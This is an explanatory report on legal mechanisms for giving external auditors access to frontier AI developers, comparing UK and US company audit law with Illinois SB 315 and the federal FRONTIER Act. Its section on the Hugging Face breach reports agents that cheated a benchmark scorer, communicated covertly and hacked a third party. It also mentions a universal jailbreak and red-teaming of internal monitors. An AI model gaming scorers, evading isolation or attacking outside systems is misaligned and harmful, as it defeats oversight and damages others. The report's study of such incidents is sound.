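# Legal mechanisms for securing external auditor access to frontier AI models

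## What external auditors need from AI developers, and what they get by agreement

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write software and answer technical questions, and when a developer connects one to tools, it can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so a frontier developer is a company that trains models above the threshold in the relevant law. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

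An external auditor, also called an evaluator or assessor, is a person or body outside the developer that checks its safety claims, its practices or its compliance with law. Examples include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a government body, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and the research labs Apollo Research and Transluce. All of them depend on the developer for access to most of what they check: the model before release, the records of its training and the people who built it. Developers mostly provide this access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, according to Brundage and colleagues, and they have a good deal of say over timing, scope and publication. By contrast, company law commonly gives the auditor of a company's accounts a right to see the books and penalises people who obstruct the audit. Whether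 law could do the same for AI auditors depends first on what they need to see.

### Four kinds of access

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. When the model processes an input, it computes layers of intermediate values, called activations, and then a probability for each word it might write next. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access by how much of the model and its computation an auditor can reach.

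Black-box access lets an auditor send the model inputs and see its outputs, but nothing else. The auditor might submit a thousand differently worded requests for help with a cyberattack and count the refusals. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its output probabilities. An auditor who can see that a refusal was only slightly more probable than a compliant answer can rework that request and use the probabilities to guide each new attempt. White-box access lets the auditor examine and run tests on the model's weights and activations. The auditor can then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether its refusals hide a dangerous skill. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as training records, internal test results, source code and conversations with staff. An auditor who has the training data can trace a fault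 to the dataset that caused it.

These do not form a hierarchy, because an auditor with all of a model's weights still cannot learn from them which tests the developer ran and discarded. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, white-box access alone does not allow any evaluation of data or methods. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that deeper access mattered much more for some audit tasks than for others.

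The boundaries between these access levels are also loose. Many current models write out their working, known as reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says black-box access can include this text. But reasoning text reveals part of how a model reached its answer, and developers guard it, so it seems to fit better under grey-box access. This ambiguity matters when drafting a clause, because an auditor promised "black-box access" could not tell whether that included the reasoning text.

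Developers' main worry about white-box access is theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any test they like on the weights but cannot copy them. Developers have also given auditors little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

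### Three questions an audit can ask

Most large developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do when a model shows one. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework says. An auditor could do this without prompting the model, because almost all the evidence comes from sources such as dated test results, minutes of the release decision, and interviews with staff.

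In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the framework, or the safety argument that a developer builds on it, is good enough. This requires access to the developer's reasoning and the raw evidence behind it. A May 2026 review was close to an adequacy assessment. METR (2026) used some nonpublic material to examine the section of Anthropic's risk report on the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey of how people used the model. It objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. Access to the model alone would not have revealed these problems.

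A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Auditors need at least black-box access to run one, and deeper access makes hidden capabilities easier to find. They also need the right version of the model. If the developer changes the safeguards after the test, the results become weak evidence about the product.

Voluntary arrangements focus mainly on model evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as model evaluations that confirm or add to claims about capabilities and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want broader audits that verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice. A company can ignore its own framework even if its model passes every test, and Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about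 a whole organisation from tests of one component.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The most detailed public account of access by agreement dates from the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but many of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. While looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer, they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. Goyal and colleagues call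 the investigation the sole external one.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR reached terms with OpenAI on 29 July, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who took part under contract to METR. The day before, METR had published a proposal that companies log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

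The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July; OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. They took no fee, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimate that they consumed about $400,000 worth. The agreement confined them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, under test only, or never intended for release?
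2. What prompts and instructions had the agents received?
3. In what order did the agents take their key actions?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change along the way?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate instances of the models collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

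OpenAI added the question about the benchmark and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which by OpenAI's account went back to May, and their compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The team had no mandate to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. Nor could it examine OpenAI's own inquiry or planned repairs.

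About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the outside investigators lacked even black-box access to it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to ask for datasets. It did get substantial material: about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text, a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits, though, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. It received the wider set on the third visit, after it had used its second draft to point out gaps.

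OpenAI and the team agreed at the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning text, compared with more than a hundred in the team's private report, and removed some context on the main model's training and use. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The team could have worded this statement differently to alert readers if OpenAI had cut something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap.

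The investigators knew while drafting that they might give developers a reason not to invite outsiders next time. They write that this influenced their judgement calls over drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. They were also short of staff, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model misled them.

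OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on 26 August, the same day as the outside team's report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside team had not seen OpenAI's document beforehand and had no mandate to confirm its claims, though most people would expect that of an auditor. Yet OpenAI seems to have been under little legal pressure to give any outsider access. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader wanted access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested legislation for incidents above a set severity.

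### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 both developers promised auditors more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that external evaluators work inside the laboratories, and on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, with access like an employee's. At the end of the month President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Who would pay these auditors, how much they would see and whom they would report to remained undecided.

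Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. It adds that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone with other significant business at the lab under assessment. The joint group would appear to rule out Accenture by that standard.

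The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced in mid-October, goes much further. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within narrow categories it fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. No other evaluator has this tier of access. Evaluators one tier down may publish without permission but receive less information. Others, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

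OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models. It presented them as support for its commitments under the accord, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, at about the time that California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

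- Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the point or Apollo can establish it independently.
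- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest yet in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. A broader assessment of its monitoring awaits agreement on scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot share results on internal-only models with the public.
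- Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves individual team members and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

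The embeddings that these reports describe are at two of the six signatories and have produced few results as of December 2026. Counting from the signing, Transluce's six weeks end in the last days of December and Apollo's four months end in March 2027. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The October review appeared within a week of the embedding and probably drew little on it, since METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports under earlier terms.

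### The case for and against relying on consent

Auditors who work by consent have produced findings that must have been unwelcome to developers, such as METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents in a project published in March 2026, and one METR employee and one Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI in a project published in October. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Access by agreement can also be arranged faster than a legislature can act. Six METR researchers had laptops about a month after Amodei's essay. Consent also encourages candour. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had built its datasets, and found them forthcoming, whereas a company that fears penalties might route every such question through its lawyers.

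The main objection to these arrangements predates them all. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that whoever controls access can in effect veto the scrutiny, and that a developer must also give up some control over who the auditors are, what they ask, how they are paid and what happens to their results. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI kept control of the scope, access and redactions. Under the November agreements, it often has a say in who the auditors are as well.

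Government auditors face the same obstacle. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, it found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across the board, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

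Agreements also do little for the employees auditors rely on. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would limit what employees tell auditors.

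METR's experience in the autumn is probably the best evidence on this question. After Anthropic and OpenAI made near-identical public pledges, METR got an employee's view of Anthropic and freedom to publish, while its access at OpenAI covered a single training run, with the rest still under negotiation. The auditor was the same, so the difference came from the developers' choices and not from METR's competence. Those choices can change next year, and a developer that never made a pledge need not give any access. Model evaluations can still work tolerably well under these conditions, but compliance audits are far more exposed, because a developer that has broken its own framework also decides which records the auditor sees. thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

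### What a legal right would change

If OpenAI broke a promise in its access agreement with Apollo, Apollo could presumably sue, but only over what OpenAI had promised. The public is not a party to the contract, and a developer that promises nothing can refuse access without breaching one. If auditors had a right to information backed by a sanction, they would not have to accept a narrower audit to keep the developer's goodwill. A developer that refused them information would need a lawful ground, and an identifiable person might have to answer for the refusal.

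Company law has several devices of this sort. A company's financial auditor can demand its records and require explanations, and officers who mislead the auditor risk personal penalties. Companies above certain size thresholds must be audited, and shareholders who meet a proper-purpose test may inspect the books themselves. The auditor's right to information is the place to start, because a penalty for refusal works only if the auditor has a right to what was refused.

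## How company law gives financial auditors a right to information

A financial auditor is an accountant from outside a company who checks its annual accounts and reports on them to the shareholders. In the UK, the auditor's right to information comes from *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006), described here as it stood in August 2026. The United States relies more on indirect pressure. Federal law gives the auditor of a listed company no comparable general right, but the company needs an auditor's opinion to stay listed, and an auditor who has seen too little information cannot give a clean opinion.

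The UK right is well established. Parliament enacted most of the present wording in 2004, in a provision headed *Auditors' rights to information*. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), the current sections restate earlier law.

### Who must answer, and who decides what is necessary

*Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) gives the auditor access at all times to the company's books, accounts and vouchers, in whatever form the company holds them. Vouchers are the documents behind the entries in the books, such as invoices and receipts. Books seldom explain why a figure is what it is, so the auditor may also require information and explanations from:

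- any officer or employee of the company;
- anyone who holds the company's books, accounts or vouchers, or is accountable for them;
- any subsidiary incorporated in the UK, along with its officers, employees and auditor and anyone who holds its books;
- anyone who was in one of these positions at the time the question concerns.

Former staff must also answer the auditor's questions, so directors cannot stop an employee from answering by dismissing her. They also cannot choose whom the auditor speaks to, whereas OpenAI can do so with Apollo under their November agreement.

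The auditor may ask for whatever it "thinks necessary" for its duties, so a finance director who considers a question irrelevant still has to answer it. The wording doesn't require the auditor's view to be reasonable, though a court would presumably expect it to be honestly held. The main limit is that the request must relate to the auditor's duties. An auditor must form an opinion on whether the accounts give a true and fair view, and must investigate whether the company kept adequate records and whether the accounts agree with them. It could therefore demand a sales contract that determines which year a payment belongs to, but would struggle to justify demanding a product's safety tests unless they were relevant to a figure in the accounts.

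Section 499 has no exception for trade secrets or for material the company has promised a third party it will keep confidential. *Directors' duties*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, mentions only one exception, for information subject to lawyers' privilege. Anthropic's agreement with METR also excludes customer data and details of model architecture.

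### Legal privilege and self-incrimination

Legal professional privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and some documents prepared for litigation. Section 499 does not require anyone to disclose information if a claim to privilege could succeed in legal proceedings. A company cannot withhold a contract from its auditor by sending a copy to its lawyers, because the contract was never privileged. It can withhold the lawyers' advice on whether the contract is enforceable, even if the auditor needs that advice to judge how much the company may owe. The exception probably causes the most trouble after something has gone wrong, when a company may ask its lawyers to run the internal inquiry and then claim privilege over what they produce.

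The law also gives some protection to people who answer the auditor, because prosecutors cannot use a person's statement to the auditor as evidence against that person, except in a prosecution under section 501 for misleading or refusing the auditor. If a bookkeeper admits to the auditor that she falsified invoices, prosecutors cannot use the admission to prove that she did so, but they can still use the invoices. The protection applies only in criminal proceedings, and on its wording it would not stop prosecutors from using her statement against a colleague.

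### Subsidiaries abroad

A UK statute cannot easily compel a manager in Singapore to answer questions, so section 500 of the Act (*Auditor's right to information from overseas subsidiaries*) works through the parent company. The auditor may require the parent to obtain information from the foreign subsidiary, its staff, its auditor, and people who hold its books. The parent must then take all the steps reasonably open to it. A parent that controls the subsidiary's board can usually instruct the directors and replace them if they refuse. If a foreign secrecy law forbids the disclosure, the parent may have no reasonable step left, in which case it has done its duty.

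The auditor has weaker rights here than under section 499. It has no direct access to the subsidiary's books and can ask only for what it "may reasonably require", so the parent can dispute whether a request is reasonable. Auditors fill some of the gap by contract. ICAEW's *Guidance on audit regulation 3.13 access to audit working papers* is for UK auditors who need the papers of an audit firm outside the European Economic Area. It offers wording for a note to the foreign firm and for the UK client's engagement letter, the contract that sets the terms of an audit. An auditor that still cannot get the papers must record, and keep evidence of, the steps it took and why they failed.

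The right also extends to a company's subsidiaries but not to its parent. The auditor of a UK subsidiary cannot use either section to question an American parent, unless the parent holds the subsidiary's books. Most of the best-known frontier developers are American, so a UK law copied from these sections would achieve little if it applied only to their British subsidiaries.

### The duty to report what is missing

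Under section 498, an auditor who fails to obtain all the information and explanations it believes necessary must say so in its report. The company and the auditor cannot agree to leave this statement out. A qualified auditor who knowingly or recklessly causes the report to omit it commits an offence under *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* and faces a fine. Where the auditor is a firm, the senior auditor signs the report in their own name, so readers generally know who was responsible.

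Under section 498, an auditor who needed information and did not get it must say so in the report, even if everyone involved had a lawful reason to withhold it. The section has no exception for privileged material, or for a foreign subsidiary's records that the parent could not reasonably obtain. In some cases this duty may be more valuable than the right to demand information, because it prevents a company from presenting an incomplete audit as a complete one. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had only a weaker version of this safeguard, by agreement with OpenAI.

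Section 498 does not require the auditor to reveal who refused, or why. *ISA 705 (Revised)*, a professional standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out three kinds of modified opinion. A qualified opinion means the accounts are sound except for a stated matter. An adverse opinion means they are wrong as a whole, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not form an opinion. Missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, because an adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong.

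### Removal and resignation

UK law makes it difficult for a company to replace an auditor who keeps asking for a document, and for the auditor to leave quietly. Directors cannot dismiss the auditor mid-term. Shareholders can do so by majority vote at a meeting, but the auditor may first make written representations, which the company must normally send to every shareholder. At a listed company, bank or insurer, a court can also remove the auditor on proper grounds, which do not include a difference of opinion over audit procedures.

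Departing auditors must often explain why they are leaving. The auditor of a "public interest company", which broadly means a bank, an insurer or a company with securities on a UK regulated market, must give a statement of reasons whenever it leaves, and its resignation has no effect without one. At any other company, an auditor can leave without a statement at the end of its normal term. It can also do so earlier if its reasons are on a short exempt list, such as the winding-up of the company, and nothing needs the attention of shareholders or creditors. An auditor who resigned mid-year because managers withheld contracts would have to make the statement, but could avoid it by waiting a few months for the term to end, which looks like a gap in the rules. These looser rules would generally apply to an AI developer that had not listed its shares.

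If the statement raises matters that shareholders or creditors should know about, it reaches several audiences:

1. The auditor sends it to the company, with a copy to the relevant audit authority.
2. Within 14 days the company must either circulate it to everyone entitled to receive the accounts or apply to a court to stop it. The court can agree if the auditor is using the statement to get needless publicity for something defamatory.
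3. If the auditor receives no notice of a court application within 21 days, it has another seven days to send a copy to the registrar of companies.

When an auditor leaves early, the company must normally give the audit authority its own account of the reasons, or endorse the auditor's, within 28 days. The authority can then compare the company's account with the auditor's. An auditor who resigns with a statement of its reasons can also require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation.

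### How the United States uses the audit opinion

A company with shares listed on a US exchange must file an annual report, including audited accounts, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these audits. The auditor's access to records depends mainly on the engagement letter and the company's need for an audit opinion.

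Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor can give an unqualified opinion only if it has carried out the audit to the board's standards and concluded that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. When it cannot give one, *AS 3105* still requires the report to contain either an opinion or a statement that the auditor is unable to express one, and the auditor must give its reasons. Both standards are in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, the compilation for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

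A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps an auditor from gathering evidence it needs. The Center for Audit Quality (2020), which represents US audit firms, quotes the central rule that an auditor gives a qualified opinion when a lack of evidence, or a restriction on the scope of the audit, rules out an unqualified one and the auditor has decided not to disclaim. The decision whether to disclaim, or give no opinion, depends on how much the missing evidence matters to the accounts as a whole. If the client imposed a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

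American auditors need not report every restriction on their work. PCAOB's *AI 23* ("AI" stands for auditing interpretation) gives two common examples of restrictions, which are being unable to watch the company count its stock and being unable to write to customers to confirm what they owe. If timing made the usual procedure impossible but the auditor satisfied itself in another way, there is no significant limitation and the report need not mention one. The American rules therefore concern evidence more than access. Under section 499, by comparison, an employee who ignores a proper request may have broken the law even if the auditor later finds the answer elsewhere.

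The SEC makes these rules much harsher for listed companies. It generally does not accept accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it over scope, so a qualified opinion is of little use as a compromise. If the auditor withdraws, the company must disclose the departure and any recent disagreement over the scope of the audit, and the former auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with what the company disclosed.

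### A request for contracts under both systems

Suppose a listed group has a subsidiary that sells computing capacity. In January, the group's auditor asks for the subsidiary's five largest contracts, whose terms determine whether 40 million of revenue belongs in last year's accounts. Managers reply that the legal department is still looking for them. They hand the contracts over in June, after the filing deadline for the annual report.

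In the UK, the auditor can request the information directly from a British subsidiary, the salespeople who negotiated the contracts and the subsidiary's own auditor. It has a right to inspect only the parent's books, so it would rely on its power to require information, which presumably covers the terms of a contract. For a foreign subsidiary, it would require the information from the parent. By February it can warn the managers that unjustified delay is an offence, and it can ask a court for an injunction ordering them to comply.

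If the contracts are still missing in April, the directors must either publish on time or wait. If they publish on time, they must include a qualified report in which the auditor tells every shareholder that it did not get what it needed. This may also hold up a dividend, because the auditor would have to state in writing whether the qualification affects the company's legal ability to pay one. If they wait, the company faces penalties for publishing late, and trading in its shares may be suspended. Producing the contracts in June would not remove a published statement from the record or reverse the managers' delay.

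In the United States, the auditor makes the same request in January under its engagement letter. If managers stall, the auditor goes to the audit committee, the independent directors who hire it and resolve its disputes with management. It also looks for other evidence and might ask the customers to confirm the terms. If this satisfies the auditor, the matter ends without investors hearing of it.

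If it does not, the company reaches its filing date, usually two or three months after the year end, without an opinion that the SEC will accept. It can get a short extension by giving notice that it will be late. After that, the exchange may start proceedings to delist the shares, lenders may be entitled to call in their loans, and the company will struggle to sell new securities to the public. Once the contracts arrive in June, the auditor can finish its work and perhaps give a clean opinion, but the company has already had months of trouble. An auditor who suspects that the managers hid the contracts may no longer trust their other answers and may withdraw.

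On paper, the British auditor therefore had a way to get the contracts in February, while the American auditor could mostly just wait and warn. But the American managers had more reason to give way before the filing date. A UK listed company faces both kinds of pressure. At a private UK company run by its owners, a qualified report may do little harm, so the auditor has to rely almost entirely on the legal right.

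### What makes the right effective

A right to information lets the auditor obtain the contracts. Withholding an opinion only makes the company worse off for keeping them back, and investors still do not know what the contracts contain. However, this pressure can also apply to information the right does not cover. No auditor can compel a company to hand over its lawyers' private estimate of what a lawsuit will cost, but an auditor can decline to give a clean opinion until it has enough evidence about the lawsuit. Withholding an opinion is a drastic step, though, and an auditor paid by the company may well accept thin evidence on a small point instead.

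Both methods depend on accounting records, which company law requires businesses to keep and whose contents accountants broadly agree on. An auditor who finds a payment with no contract behind it therefore knows that something is missing. Germer (2026) applies this point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would have independent bodies assess AI developers, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*. He calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. If a developer never logged a failed safety test, an auditor could miss it even with all the rights in section 499.

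An auditor's refusal to sign also has little effect unless the company needs the opinion, and a small company that is exempt from audit does not. METR was in a similar position when it criticised Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic did not need METR's approval to keep offering its models.

Finally, a bad audit opinion has an effect only if someone acts on it. Investors and lenders know roughly what a disclaimer means, and they can sell their shares or refuse a loan. A disclaimer about an AI developer's safety claims would have no such settled meaning, and many of the people at risk would be neither investors nor customers. Legislators cannot make a market respond to an opinion, but they can attach consequences to it, as the SEC does when it rejects accounts because the auditor saw too little.

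## Access clauses in AI laws and bills

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. California and New York already regulated these companies, but neither makes them hire an auditor, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. No court has interpreted the law's access clause.

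The main U.S. federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which was still a bill in December 2026. Two clauses in its July text deal with access. Section 4(c) covers auditors who check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and Section 5(e) covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the government would license to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the power to inspect to the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than to an auditor the developer hires.

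### What the developer must show

SB 315 entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for its obligations, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not define "materials". The word easily covers test results, minutes and training logs, and might cover the model itself, but it does not naturally describe an interview with an engineer. The Act's examples of permitted security measures, such as bans on copying or removing materials, also seem to be written for documents. An auditor could argue that it needs interviews because its report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority, which an organisation chart cannot establish. That seems a fair argument for reading the clause generously, but a developer that did not want its staff interviewed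 could also argue for the narrower reading.

The FRONTIER Act would remove this doubt. Both of its clauses require timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary. Section 4(c) otherwise follows the Illinois clause so closely that its drafters probably started from it and made the additions deliberately. "Systems" presumably includes the model, but neither clause specifies black-box or white-box access. An auditor who wanted to fine-tune a copy of the model would have to show that the audit reasonably required it.

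How much an auditor can ask for also depends on what it has to check. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, which covers the developer's safety framework, the reports it publishes with each new model, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (broadly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage). The federal bill offers compliance auditors more kinds of evidence, but they would check only whether the developer followed its framework. If a developer announced that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the Illinois auditor could ask for the test results behind this claim because checking the claim is part of its job. The federal auditor would have to connect its request to a commitment in the framework.

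An IVO would have the widest task. It would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Almost any evidence about a model's dangers would be relevant, and evidence about its benefits might be too, so an IVO could perhaps ask for sales forecasts. The assessment would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

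None of the three American clauses expressly binds former staff or outsiders who hold the records, such as a cloud company that stores the training logs, so in this respect the right is narrower than the UK auditor's. SB 315 provides that the auditor "shall be granted" access but doesn't specify by whom, and section 5(e) places the duty on the developer alone.

SB 315 also gives little protection to employees who want to help the external auditor. It protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a violation to the state's emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the list doesn't include the auditor. An employee who told the auditor where to find records her company had hidden would have to rely on other law, although SB 315 would protect her if she reported the hiding to the attorney general.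 The dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals suggests that this gap could matter in practice.

### Who decides what is necessary

A UK financial auditor may require whatever it "thinks necessary". The American clauses all use "reasonably necessary", an objective test, and in a dispute only a court can authoritatively decide whether a request meets it.

SB 315 gives the auditor no clear way to enforce its right of access in court. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the Act creates no private right of action. An auditor could sue for breach of contract if its contract with the developer repeated the statutory right, so it would be wise to insist on that term before starting work. Without that term, the developer's view prevails until the attorney general acts, because the developer has the records.

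An auditor might ask for every dangerous-capability test run on a model, including those the developer discarded, and the developer might reply that its framework relies only on the final results. Under section 499 the auditor's view would prevail, but in Illinois the developer would have a reasonable case. Illinois's stricter test has some justification, because the accounts limit what a financial auditor can demand and an AI audit has no equally settled limit. But an auditor often cannot show that a document is necessary before seeing it.

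The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the IVO's access as available "at any time", but the bill itself provides for "timely access upon request". A court would apply the bill's wording, which gives the developer time to respond and probably to consult its lawyers. Access at any time would be closer to what Anthropic gave METR, whose researchers can use internal tools without asking for each document.

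### Conditions the developer may impose

Under SB 315, a developer may impose security protocols on the auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy, keep or remove materials, and may require confidentiality and review at its premises. The protocols must serve one of the listed purposes, but the Act does not require them to be reasonable or proportionate. Section 4(c) of the federal bill uses almost the same words.

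Section 5(e) is much stricter for IVOs. It requires protocols to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In constitutional cases, American courts use the phrase for restrictions that go little or no further than their purpose requires, and they would probably read it similarly here. A developer could keep its training methods on site, but it would struggle to justify banning notes on a safety test that revealed nothing commercially useful.

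Section 5(e) also omits cybersecurity, national security and public safety as reasons for a protocol. That may be an oversight, because theft of the weights is one of the main reasons to restrict an auditor. It might matter little in practice, since a developer could almost certainly call its weights a trade secret.

None of these clauses allows the developer to withhold necessary material on security grounds. A protocol can control how the auditor sees the material, but one that prevented the auditor from ever seeing it would breach the duty to give access. Some protocols might still rule out particular tests on a model. The American texts also do not mention legal privilege, which section 499 expressly protects. Courts in the United States are reluctant to read a statute as overriding privilege unless it does so clearly, so developers could probably withhold their lawyers' advice.

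### Whether Illinois penalises a refusal

Section 25 of SB 315 lists the failures for which a large developer can face a civil penalty:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
- making a false or misleading statement of the kind the Act forbids;
- failing to have a third party perform an independent audit "as required by subsection (d) of Section 10";
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
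- failing to comply with its own framework.

Refusing the auditor access is not one of the listed violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

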